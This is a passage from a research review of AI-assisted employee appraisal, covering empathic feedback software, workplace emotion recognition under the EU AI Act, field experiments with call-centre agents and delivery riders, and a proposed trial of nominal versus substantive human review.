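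An employer would be wrong to treat dislike of AI feedback as a sign of low emotional intelligence. An employee may object because the software counted her leave as low output, and a course on handling her emotions would not correct the score.

### Whether training managers would help

Managers can probably improve their emotional skills somewhat. Mehler and colleagues combined 50 studies of workplace training, with 3,233 participants and courses averaging 19 hours. Participants' emotional skills rose by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. In the 14 studies of managers, the gain was 0.34.

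This evidence is poor. Only six of the 50 studies assigned people to training at random, and 34 relied on participants' ratings of themselves. People who have just spent 19 hours learning to listen are likely to report that they listen better, even if they haven't improved. Mehler and colleagues judged nearly all the studies to have a serious or critical risk of bias, and found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

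Better-designed trials also show gains. *Development and validation of an online emotional intelligence training program* reports a randomised trial in which a ten-hour online course raised scores on an ability test and a questionnaire more than a placebo course did. The ability test was the MSCEIT, however, so doubts about what it measures apply here too.

Managers can also practise with AI. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people practised responding to someone's troubles at work or in private life, and an AI coach gave them personal feedback. About 22% improved by more than measurement error could explain, and 0.4% got worse. With instructional videos added, 26% improved. The group improved on average, but most people made no clear individual gain. The exercise taught people to respond with empathy, which is closer to softening a rating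 than to checking whether it is wrong.

It is less certain that training changes what managers do months later. Grill (2025) notes in *Recognizing employees' contribution to effectiveness and values* that research on training managers in behaviours such as giving feedback has not yet shown consistent long-term effects.

We found no studies of AI-assisted appraisal that trained managers in emotional skill or randomly varied that skill. The closest is a field experiment on employee training that Nan Jia of the University of Southern California describes in *From Overwhelmed to Empowered*. Employees who received AI-generated feedback through their managers performed better than those whose managers trained them without AI. The AI feedback worked best under managers who had strong relationships with their staff, but these relationships mattered only when employees were unsure how good the feedback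 was.

The experiment randomly assigned the AI feedback but not the quality of managers' relationships, so managers with strong relationships may also have been more experienced or had more capable teams. The same caution applies to a result from Qin and colleagues' field experiment, which compared employees evaluated by AI with those evaluated by managers. Employees evaluated by AI performed better, and managers narrowed the gap more by seeming fair than by being accurate. Neither study measured emotional intelligence. Among delivery riders, researchers have also measured perceived benevolence, the belief that an evaluator cares about the person evaluated.

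A direct test would train one of two groups of managers, chosen at random, and give both groups the same kind of AI-proposed ratings, some with known errors. Researchers would need about 136 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.34 standard deviations in the managers' skill, and probably more to detect any effect on employees. They would count how many errors each group corrected after talking to employees, and separately ask employees how fair the meeting was. They would also have to correct any remaining errors before the ratings affected anyone's pay. If training made the meetings seem fairer to employees but did not increase the number of corrections, it would have made wrong ratings easier to accept.

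## Software that expresses empathy or reads emotions

Software companies use words such as "empathy" for two different technologies. In the first, a language model takes in a score, some records and an instruction to be supportive, and returns warm feedback such as "April looks like it was a hard month, and your patience with customers still came through." It can write this without any information about how the employee feels. The second, emotion recognition, takes in signs such as a face, a voice or a written message and returns a label such as "frustrated, 82%".

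| Technology | What it takes in | What it puts out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmly worded feedback | A score, records, the employee's messages | Supportive sentences | Makes a wrong score sound considerate |
| Emotion recognition from the body | Face, voice, posture, typing rhythm | A label or score for a feeling | Mistakes an expression for a feeling |
| Emotion analysis of text | Emails, chats, survey comments | A label or score for a feeling | Misses context and whatever the writer left out |

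A chatbot can combine them, for example by detecting stress in an employee's messages and replying with encouragement.

### A survey of employees who found HR software empathic

*Bridging People and Technology* (2025) surveyed 359 employees in China who used AI at work. The employees first rated how empathic their employer's HR software was, and two weeks later answered questions about their engagement and job satisfaction. A month after the first questionnaire, they said whether they were thinking of quitting, and their supervisors rated their performance.

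Employees who found the software more empathic were more engaged, engaged employees were more satisfied, and satisfied employees performed better and thought less about leaving. However, the connection between empathy and performance was tiny. It ran through two kinds of engagement, and multiplying the coefficients along each path gives its size:

- engagement with the job: 0.17 × 0.20 × 0.28 ≈ 0.01
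- engagement with the organisation: 0.42 × 0.19 × 0.28 ≈ 0.02

Together, these imply that an employee who rates the software one standard deviation more empathic will perform about 0.03 standard deviations better, which would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The paper advises caution about effects this small.

Even this may not be an effect of the software, because the researchers didn't vary how empathic it was, and contented employees may rate everything higher. Asking the questions weeks apart reduces the influence of a passing mood, but doesn't help if employees are contented the whole time.

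The measure of empathy was also loose. Employees rated whether the software understood their needs, gave them individual attention, was available at convenient times and recognised their emotions. A system could score well on availability by running at all hours. None of the four questions covered whether its assessments were right or whether an employee could challenge them.

### Human-like managers that break promises

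Some designers go further and give the software a name, a face and a conversational manner. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Groningen, tested whether these features make people more forgiving.

In the first of two vignette experiments, 258 British employees imagined working for a robot manager. Some read about "Robo3000", a machine in the IT department that they could reach only by chat. Others read about a robot called "Lily Adams" or "Noah Adams", which had a human-looking picture, an office on their floor and normal working hours. In the scenario, the robot had broken its promises after two years. Some participants read that they had received no bonus or raise despite excellent evaluations, and others that the robot had broken promises about support, such as training and time off.

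A second experiment used different promises and had 248 British and American employees say how such a manager would treat employees in general. The table shows participants' ratings of how fair the outcomes were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Broken promise | Machine-like manager | Human-like manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay | 1.88 | 2.42 |
| 1 | Support | 2.38 | 2.21 |
| 2 | Pay | 3.20 | 3.35 |
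| 2 | Support | 3.40 | 3.62 |

In the first experiment, people who lost their bonus and raise found the same loss somewhat less unfair when the manager seemed human. The gap of 0.54 points is barely larger than chance would explain, and the second experiment did not reproduce it. Fousiani and colleagues had originally predicted that broken promises of support would seem less fair than broken promises about pay, but they reversed the prediction after seeing the first results.

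The second experiment did find an indirect effect through rigidity. The machine-like manager seemed more rigid when it broke promises about pay (6.13 out of 7) than about support (5.36), and people who thought a manager was rigid also thought it was less fair. Fousiani and colleagues suggest that employers might consider human-like features, but the averages only weakly support this. After broken pay promises, the human-like manager seemed only slightly less rigid than the machine-like one (5.88 versus 6.13), a difference that could easily be due to chance. After broken promises of support, it seemed more rigid (6.00 versus 5.36).

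Fousiani and colleagues warn that such features may create an "illusion of fairness" and weaken accountability. An employee who is angry with "Noah" may not think to ask which director decided against paying the bonuses. Pan and colleagues' survey also linked human-like AI to slightly higher satisfaction, but this does not show the appraisals were fair.

### The same sympathy from a person and from AI

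*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. The researchers attributed AI-generated empathic replies to either a person or an AI. Participants rated identical replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them, according to Hebrew University, where the lead researchers work.

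The difference held for short and long replies, fast and slow ones, and several language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the other person and sharing their feelings. This makes sense because the truth of "I feel for you" depends on who writes it, unlike that of "You covered for two colleagues in April". Feedback software may therefore do better to describe the employee's circumstances accurately than to express sympathy, although these studies did not test that in appraisals.

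Managers who paste AI-written sympathy into a review also risk seeming less empathic. Rubin and colleagues found that people thought a supposedly human reply was less empathic if they suspected AI had helped with it, even though nobody had prompted the suspicion. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a person's reply than get a chatbot's immediately. An employee with a low rating may likewise value a meeting the following week more than an immediate AI-written message of sympathy.

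These interactions were brief, and Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that longer ones need more research. An employee who has used the same software for a year may react differently.

### Why warmth doesn't make an assessment better

The support agent whose score of 2.6 didn't account for the complaint tickets she had taken over could receive either of two messages. One reads, "Your score is 2.6, based on reply times." The other gives the same score but thanks her for her patience and acknowledges a demanding spring. She may well prefer the second, but the score is still wrong, and the message may leave out which records it came from and who can change it.

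Employees' satisfaction could therefore rise after the company rewrites its messages, even if every rating stays the same.

There is still a good case for warm wording, because a curt message can make a correct rating needlessly hurtful. Software can word the twelfth review of the day as carefully as the first, while a tired manager may not. People also tend to feel more empathy for those close to them, so a manager may be gentle with a favourite and brusque with everyone else. Software could show every employee the same courtesy.

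Warmth might even help correct errors, if employees who feel less attacked are more willing to mention what the records missed. It could equally make them feel ungrateful for complaining. None of the studies above counted errors, so they can't show which effect is stronger. An employer could find out by randomly assigning half its staff to receive plain messages and the other half warm ones. Both versions should link to the records and name someone who can correct them. If people like the warm messages but report fewer real mistakes, the employer should change the messages.

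### How well software reads emotions

Several companies, including HireVue, Emotiv and Cogito, have developed technology that they claim gives insight into employees' emotional or mental states, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The technology relies on biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body, movements or behavior.

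The weak point of software that reads emotions is inferring a feeling from an expression. Facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions, but *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a review that found no support for treating a given expression as a reliable sign of one emotion in every context. An employee may frown because she is angry, is concentrating, or has the sun in her eyes.

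Developers acknowledge some of these limits. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR via Fusion of Facial Images* (2026), which combines facial images with electrical signals from the face's muscles, warns that emotion recognition can have cultural, demographic and individual biases. Collecting more data on one person won't necessarily correct these biases. If software misreads an employee's resting face as hostile, it will repeat the mistake on every call.

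Even a fairly accurate system will raise more false alarms than correct ones if the emotion it detects is rare enough. In a hypothetical example, an agent is angry in 50 of 1,000 calls, and the software flags 80% of the angry calls and 10% of the calm ones. It will flag 40 angry calls and 95 calm ones, so about 70% of its warnings will be wrong.

Inferring someone's psychology from text is also uncertain. Horiuchi describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. On average, the estimates correlated with their self-descriptions at .29. At that level, if a model rated one of two people as more anxious, their self-descriptions would put them in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Newer models may do better, and personality isn't the same as emotion. Horiuchi also cites research that used smartphone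 data to predict changes in the severity of individual people's depression. But neither study tested whether an employer could fairly use such estimates to judge someone.

Some developers let the software withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) proposes a method that mathematically limits the average error across all moments considered, but not the error rate among the predictions the system makes. If a system considers 1,000 moments, makes predictions for 100 and gets 50 wrong, its errors amount to only 5% of all moments, but half of the predictions the manager sees are wrong. The paper recommends telling people that the system is monitoring them and having a person review high-stakes predictions.

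A manager reviewing the software's output can check "missed 25 days" against an attendance record, but there is no such record for "was angry on Tuesday". If the employee says she was concentrating, the manager has to choose between her account and the software's reading. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that most work on the ethics of emotion AI covers who protects the data and where employers may use the technology, but not who has the final say over what an emotion means.

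There is less evidence on how workers respond to emotion recognition than on how accurate it is. The same paper cites research on how people perceive its risks on social media, but social media users can close an app more easily than an employee can leave a monitored job. Employees who know that a camera is scoring their mood will probably smile more, so the software would be measuring how well they fake a good mood.

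### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet.

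The ban applies even when a person reviews the results. For example, an employer may not use a camera to infer that an employee is unhappy, even if a well-trained manager checks every result.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the ban responds to doubts about the science and to the imbalance of power at work. They also give examples of what it covers:

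| Use of AI | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger by webcam and voice | Yes |
| Tracking customers' anger by voice | No |
| Inferring a team's emotional tone from faces and voices on video calls | Yes |
| Inferring emotions from how someone types | Yes |
| Inferring emotions from what someone writes | No |
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | No |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
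| Detecting burnout or depression among staff | Yes |

The medical exception is narrow. It covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and can also cover help for employees who are autistic, blind or deaf. It does not cover monitoring of general stress or wellbeing. The safety exception protects life and health, not property. An employer may measure stress if a lapse would be dangerous, for example near hazardous machinery, but can't reuse the data to assess performance.

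The European Commission also accepts call-centre staff using emotion recognition for their own training, but only if the results don't go to HR and can't affect assessment or promotion. None of these permitted uses therefore allows an employer to include an employee's inferred emotions in her appraisal.

### Text analysis and other gaps

The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use such data, based on the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". Under that interpretation, the ban doesn't cover software that works from written text. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

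If the Commission is right, an employer may not infer anger from an agent's voice but may be able to infer it from her chat messages. A transcript of her calls is a harder case, because the words are text but came from her voice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises a similar doubt about software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods or intentions such as a plan to resign.

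Horiuchi criticises rules that depend on the source of the data. An applicant whom software labels "emotionally unstable" faces the same harm whether the label came from a wearable device or her old posts. Horiuchi would apply a common set of rules whenever technology attributes a mental state to an identifiable person, and add stricter duties for more intrusive methods. This would close the gap for text, but it needs careful limits to avoid regulating ordinary communication. Nobody has tested the scheme.

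The GDPR still applies to text analysis, and software that evaluates employees from their messages would count as high-risk under the AI Act. Even before the ban on emotion recognition, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings in a 2022 case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer.

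The ban also leaves a gap because it excludes customers. An employer could measure how angry an agent's callers sound and use the result in her score. This probably falls outside the ban because the software doesn't infer the agent's feelings, although it would still be a high-risk use. Like customer satisfaction scores, it would penalise agents who take the hardest cases.

### What either technology could add to a review

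Warmly worded software would be most useful before a rating is final. It could ask every employee what the records leave out, help them organize their answer, and send it to the manager with the relevant documents. This would give shy employees and those with impatient managers the same opportunity to speak as their colleagues. The message should make clear that software wrote it and name the person who will read the reply.

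Text analysis could be more useful on managers' drafts than on employees' messages. It could flag a hostile sentence before the employee reads it, so the manager could check the sentence against the facts. Where the law allows emotion recognition from faces or voices, a manager should treat a "frustrated" label as, at most, a reason to ask a question. The label is not evidence of poor performance, since the employee may be frustrated because her score is wrong.

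Neither technology can replace human review. Even software that found the agent's missing tickets and described them kindly could only propose a new rating. Someone with the authority to change the 2.6 would still have to check the tickets, hear her account and take responsibility for the decision.

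## What studies in working organisations have found

In most research on AI-assisted evaluation, participants imagine a performance review. A smaller group of studies followed employees who received assessments of their own work. Few of these studies assigned the assessments at random, and none appears to have compared substantive human review with nominal review.

### An experiment at a debt-collection call centre

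*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a field experiment with 265 new employees of a large financial company in Asia. The employees phoned borrowers whose payments were more than 15 days overdue. Each made 100 calls a day and received a daily email that quoted mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

For a month, the company randomly varied whether a manager or the quality control department's AI system produced this feedback. It separately varied whether the email named the source as "a manager in the quality control department" or the AI system. Some emails therefore named the wrong source, and neither the employees nor the managers knew this. This design separates the effect of the feedback itself from the effect of disclosing its source. Vignette experiments on authorship measure only the disclosure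 effect.

| Who produced the feedback | Whom the email named | Employees | Average daily collections | Increase over the previous month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Managers | 66 | 10,489 | 9.5% |
| Managers | AI | 66 | 9,994 | 4.0% |
| AI | Managers | 69 | 11,882 | 24.2% |
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 | 19.3% |

The amounts are in local currency, in which 10,000 was worth about $1,425. On average, employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received managers' feedback. Employees who were told that their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who were told it came from a manager. An employer that openly replaced its managers' feedback with the AI's would increase the amount collected by about 7% (first row to last). To get the larger gain in the third row, it would have to falsely tell employees that the AI's feedback came from a manager.

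The AI's emails each pointed out about 24 mistakes, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions per mistake. But each of the six managers reviewed about 110 calls a day, which leaves less than four and a half minutes per call in an eight-hour day. The AI might have had a smaller advantage over managers with fewer calls to review.

After the experiment, employees answered questions about their trust in the feedback's quality and their fear of being replaced by AI. Those who were told that AI had produced the feedback trusted it 0.8 points less and were more afraid of losing their jobs. But employees who actually received AI feedback trusted it 4.7 points more than those who received managers' feedback. The content therefore affected their trust much more than the label, although Tong and colleagues emphasise the label in their discussion.

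The loss from disclosure was clear among employees who had been at the company for up to about three months, but it was not distinguishable from zero among those who had been there for four months or more. Tong and colleagues suggest that longer-serving employees feel more secure, and that companies could give AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months. Each of the four tenure groups was also so small that a moderate loss could have gone undetected, and employees who stay longer may differ from those who leave.

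The month-to-month changes in employees' collections were also unusually uniform. Before the experiment, employees' daily collections had a standard deviation of 1,397, but the published figures imply that the month-to-month change had a standard deviation of at most about 260 within any group. That is surprising for work that depends on whether randomly assigned borrowers pay, and it makes a replication more valuable.

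The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of technology. Its system transcribed calls, compared them with model scripts and retrieved standard recommendations from a company database, whereas a current language model can write its own advice. Employees are also much more familiar with AI now.

For human oversight, the main limitation is that nobody reviewed the AI's feedback before employees received it. The experiment compared managers with software and did not test managers who check the software's feedback. The feedback was also for training, and the personnel department kept all decisions on promotion and dismissal, so the results don't show how employees would respond to an AI rating that could get them dismissed.

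### Later studies of AI feedback at work

*The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* reports a later, large randomised field experiment in which an "AI supervisor" collected data on sales workers and gave them feedback. The lowest-ranked workers became more productive, while the highest-ranked became less productive, largely because they engaged customers less efficiently. An employer that looked only at the average effect could miss this decline among its highest-ranked workers.

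In other studies, managers passed AI feedback on to employees. The later experiment that Jia describes compared managers who did this with managers who had no AI feedback, so it shows the effect of adding AI but not whether managers improved on what the AI could do alone. A 2020 paper by Jia and others, cited by Tong and colleagues, found that managers with strong interpersonal skills communicated AI feedback more effectively than the AI did alone. That finding is about how well managers communicate feedback, not whether they check that it is right.

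Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial company where trainers met each call-centre agent for 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Trainers used to choose three calls per agent to discuss, but both they and the agents complained that the calls were unrepresentative. In 2023 the company began giving trainers an AI analysis of every call. The trainers decided what to share with the agents, who never saw the analysis directly.

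The company introduced the system in two teams in May and two more in July, while a fifth team continued without it. This let Fouarge and colleagues compare changes in teams that had the system with changes in those that did not yet have it. Their data covered 147 agents and nearly 188,000 calls. After adjusting for how long agents had worked there, they estimated that the average time to handle a call fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%. Without that adjustment, the estimate was as high as 14%. The reduction was larger for newer agents (17%) than for experienced ones (7%), and customers seemed slightly more satisfied.

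This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The company says it had no particular reason for choosing which teams went first, but it did not choose them at random. Fouarge and colleagues also calculate the statistical uncertainty as if the company had assigned each agent separately, when it assigned only five teams, each with its own trainer. One unusually good trainer could influence a whole team's result. The teams' figures look similar before the change, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

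The trainers met several conditions for substantive review, since they had the underlying data, knew the job and could ignore the software's findings. However, no group of agents received the AI's analysis without a trainer, so the study can't show how much the trainers' judgement contributed. It also measured speed, the company's main target, and did not count errors in the AI's assessments.

Eijkenboom, Dijksman and Steens (2024), in *Wie nehmen Beschäftigte die Rolle von KI in der Leistungsbewertung und Weiterbildung*, examined what employees thought of an AI coaching tool in the call centre of a large European financial organisation. Employees valued its data-driven feedback and the way it identified specific skills to improve, but they might react differently to a tool that set their pay.

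### Delivery riders with and without human managers

The most detailed study of human managers who could correct an AI system comes from food delivery in China. For *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, Li and Bitterly (2024) surveyed 400 riders. Half worked under AI alone, through an app that assigned their orders, penalised delays and could end their work without human involvement. The other half used the same kind of app but also had human managers. According to Li and Bitterly's later account for the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, these managers held daily check-ins, adjusted unfair assignments and helped riders challenge automated penalties.

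The riders rated their platform's management on scales from 1 to 7. For benevolence, they rated how kind, warm and caring it was. The last column shows the gap after Li and Bitterly adjusted for 19 other characteristics, such as income, training and age, as reported in their *Online Supplement*.

| Rating | AI alone | AI and human managers | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.62 | 4.33 | −0.71 | −0.49 |
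| Benevolence | 3.44 | 4.90 | −1.46 | −1.09 |
| Ability | 4.79 | 5.21 | −0.42 | −0.09 |
| Integrity | 4.35 | 4.77 | −0.42 | +0.23 |

The largest gap by far was in benevolence. The adjusted gap in trust was barely distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted gaps in ability and integrity were not distinguishable from zero. Even riders with human managers rated their trust only slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

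The riders were not randomly assigned to these groups. Those managed by AI alone were "crowdsourced" riders, who had more freedom to choose their orders and hours. They had also done the job for longer on average and received less training. According to the supplement, a bad experience with a particular manager could lead a rider to switch to AI management. If many riders did this, the AI group would contain more people who distrust management of any kind.

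Adjusting for such differences accounts only for those the survey measured, and it can also remove part of the effect. For example, if human managers earn trust partly by training riders, comparing riders with equal training understates how much the managers add to trust.

The human managers also did several things at once. Riders may have trusted them because they fixed bad assignments, won back unfair fines, or simply talked to riders every morning. An employer that copies only the morning meetings can't expect the same result. The survey did not record how many assignments or fines the managers changed, so it can't show whether they made the system more accurate. Riders in the two groups reported spending about the same amount of time disputing fines. This could mean that the managers' help made little difference, or that it made more disputes worth pursuing.

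Li and Bitterly report that riders trusted the combined system more when the managers' work was visible, for example when a manager publicly intervened after the AI had wrongly penalised someone. This matters to employers because a manager may correct ratings for years without employees knowing. However, the survey had no question about visibility, so the claim probably rests on their interviews with 20 riders in Shenzhen. Interviews are a good way to discover that visibility might matter, but they can't show how much.

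### The same act from a person and from AI

Li and Bitterly followed the survey with experiments. These avoid the survey's problem of unequal groups but rely on imagined situations. In one, 400 American employees imagined delivering food for a company where "Ari" assigned orders, tracked delays and deducted money after complaints. Ari was a regional manager in one version and an AI system in the other. Participants trusted the AI less than the manager. They also saw it as less benevolent, which helped to explain the gap in trust.

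Two further experiments varied how much empathy the situation called for. In the first, some participants imagined that another driver hit them on their last delivery of the day, while others imagined an uneventful trip. According to HKUST, the accident made people more eager to switch away from AI management. In the second, participants asked for a week off, either for a holiday or after their mother's death. All the requests were approved, with the same email from either a senior manager or an AI. Having an AI manager bothered people more when they were bereaved than when they wanted a holiday.

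These results suggest that, in appraisals, employees will care most about having a human manager when a rating concerns something painful, such as a drop in output during an illness. They may care much less when it is a routine report of response times. Li and Bitterly did not test appraisals, so this is an inference.

The experiments also make the survey's findings about human managers less encouraging. "Ari" did exactly the same things in both versions, yet people trusted the human more. Some of the riders' extra trust could therefore come simply from having a person present, even one who never corrected anything. If so, a nominal reviewer might gain some trust that she hasn't earned.

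However, people do not always trust a human manager more than an algorithm. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022), a poster presenting an early version of the research, compared supportive and abusive workplaces. In supportive workplaces, people rated their trust at 4.50 for a human manager and 3.34 for an algorithm. In abusive ones, the ratings were nearly the same, at 1.85 for a human manager and 1.89 for an algorithm.

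### What one questionnaire can't show

In a much more common kind of study, employees answer a single questionnaire about how much human oversight their employer's AI has and how much they trust it. The researchers then report the correlation between the two answers. Pan and colleagues' survey of American employees is one example, and its results depend heavily on which other answers the analysis includes.

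The riders' survey shows why such correlations are hard to interpret. Riders who thought management was more benevolent also trusted it more, with a correlation of .57. Unlike the comparison between the survey's two groups, this correlation depends on riders' opinions of who managed them. Kindness may produce trust, but there are at least two other explanations for the correlation.

One problem is shared-method bias, which arises when the same people answer every question by the same method at the same time. The questionnaire included the statement "I have never said something negative about a customer, even in private." Agreement with it should be unrelated to the management's qualities, but it correlated at .25 with trust in management and .27 with ratings of the management's ability. Some riders probably gave favourable answers to everything, perhaps because they were content or wanted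 to make a good impression.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share *s* of the variation in each answer comes from this general tendency. Two answers with nothing else in common will then have a correlation of *s*. If the observed correlation is *r*, the correlation between what remains of the two answers is

(*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

With *r* = .57 and *s* = .25, the result is about .42, so the link between benevolence and trust remains but is weaker. The right value of *s* is uncertain. Riders who found their job meaningful also trusted management more, with a correlation of .44. If that correlation came entirely from the general tendency, only about .22 would remain for benevolence and trust. The general tendency probably doesn't explain all of it, since good management can make a job more meaningful.

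The other explanation is reverse causation. A rider whose pay always arrives correctly may come to trust the platform, and then describe its managers as kind because she trusts it. Li and Bitterly's analysis attributes 0.59 points of the 0.71-point gap in trust between the two groups to benevolence, but it assumes that benevolence leads to trust. The survey alone can't confirm that direction, although the experiments make it more plausible.

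Surveys about oversight have the same two problems. An employee who trusts her employer may assume that somebody checks the AI's ratings without having seen anyone do it. Her answers would add to a correlation between oversight and trust even if her manager approves every rating without reading it. An employer that hired more reviewers because of this correlation might see no increase in trust.

Some researchers ask their questions at different times to reduce shared-method bias. The publisher KeAi describes a survey of 242 Chinese delivery riders, conducted in two rounds a month apart. Riders who reported more tracking and evaluation by the algorithm were more inclined to quit, partly because they felt worse off than others. Clear guidance from the algorithm reduced this inclination. As in the survey on empathic HR software, the delay doesn't remove the influence of lasting discontent. The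 rider survey also measured inclination to quit rather than actual departures.

A better survey would measure oversight from the employer's logs instead of asking employees. Researchers could check which records managers opened and how many ratings they changed, then compare this with employees' trust. Oversight and trust would no longer be measured with the same questionnaire, but managers who check carefully may also be better managers in other ways, which could also raise trust.

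### A review of nine studies

Jebaratnam's *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* summarises a rapid evidence assessment (a faster, less exhaustive form of systematic review) of nine empirical studies of AI performance evaluation published between 2019 and 2025. According to the summary, AI consistently made evaluations more reliable and better at prediction, but this did not automatically make employees trust them or find them fair. Perceived fairness depended mainly on transparency, explanations, careful use of data and employee involvement. Organisations that kept human oversight also reported more trust.

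The summary doesn't name the nine studies, give the size of any effect or distinguish experiments from surveys. If most of the evidence on oversight comes from organisations that chose to adopt it, those organisations may already have had better relations with their staff.

The experiments on loans and hiring also contradict parts of the review. Explanations did not make the loan procedure seem significantly fairer, and job seekers cared a good deal about accuracy. The review is best treated as a list of practices worth testing.

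### The trial that is missing

The obvious way to test whether substantive review works is to assign it at random. The nearest existing experiment is the online game in which workers tried to make a pickaxe. In addition to the difference in grades, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* reports that workers earned an average of 29 cents per round from human managers, 18 cents from an algorithm, and 26 cents from human managers who saw that algorithm's recommendation. Giving people the final say thus closed most of the pay gap. But the experiment did not vary how carefully managers reviewed the recommendation, and higher grades were not necessarily more accurate.

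A workplace trial could use the same software for everyone and vary only the review.

| Group | What the manager does | What the employee learns |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing before the employee sees the rating | Software produced the rating |
| Nominal review | Receives a finished rating and can approve it with one click | Her manager approved the software's rating |
| Substantive review | Rates the employee first, reads the records, hears her account and can change the result | What her manager checked and why the rating did or didn't change |

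Researchers should assign whole teams to each trial group, because a manager who learns to check one employee's records will probably check the others' too. Every group should have the same explanations and right to appeal. Otherwise the trial would have the same problem as the riders' case, where several safeguards were introduced together.

Researchers could also use the substantive group to answer the question about visibility. Half of its teams would see the manager's reasons and corrections, while the other half would learn only that she had reviewed the rating. Both halves would receive equally careful reviews, so any difference in trust would come from seeing her work. Unlike the debt-collection experiment, this test would not require anyone to lie about who did what.

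Measuring accuracy is the hardest part. Experienced assessors could rate a sample of employees from the full records and the employees' own accounts, without knowing the software's rating or which study group the case came from. If two assessors agreed as closely as supervisors do in non-managerial jobs (a reliability of .68), averaging their ratings would raise the reliability only to about .81. Researchers should therefore also count errors in checkable facts, such as absences and missed deadlines.

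Appeals are easy to count but hard to interpret. Employees might appeal less because their ratings are better, or because a considerate manager has talked them out of it. The assessors' ratings can distinguish these explanations by showing how many underrated employees appealed and how many of them got a correction.

The trial would have to be large. If 10% of ratings are wrong without review and 5% are wrong after substantive review, researchers would need about 435 employees per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Employees on the same team share a manager, so their results tend to be similar and each adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 within teams, researchers would need about 630 employees per group, or 1,900 in total. That would also be enough to detect a difference in trust about half as large as the unadjusted gap between the riders.

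Detecting a change in turnover requires far more people. To detect a fall from 15% to 12% a year, a study would need about 2,040 employees in each of three groups, or more than 6,100 in total, even before adjusting for the grouping of employees into teams. Few employers are that large, but experiments of nearly that size are possible. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a four-week trial in which the Chinese company Alibaba randomly gave some of 5,940 customer service agents an AI assistant.

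Companies can also vary human supervision of AI at random. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer service workers, some of whom supervised an AI that handled chats. Alibaba paid the workers by the number of chats, whether the AI or a person handled them, so they had no direct financial reason to prefer either. An appraisal trial should likewise avoid rewarding managers for agreeing or disagreeing with the software, but it shouldn't pay them per review, because that would encourage them to hurry.

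The group with no review also raises a legal and ethical problem, since someone could miss a promotion because of a wrong rating. Ratings in all three groups should remain provisional until the researchers have measured them, and every employee should then receive a substantive review before the rating affects her pay or job. This protects employees but makes the groups more alike afterwards, so the researchers would learn less about turnover than about accuracy and trust. A longer trial could follow turnover for a year if the ratings guided only training and other minor decisions.

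Comparing nominal with substantive review would give the most useful result. If both raised trust equally but only substantive review reduced errors, employers could not treat employees' trust as evidence that reviewers were catching mistakes.
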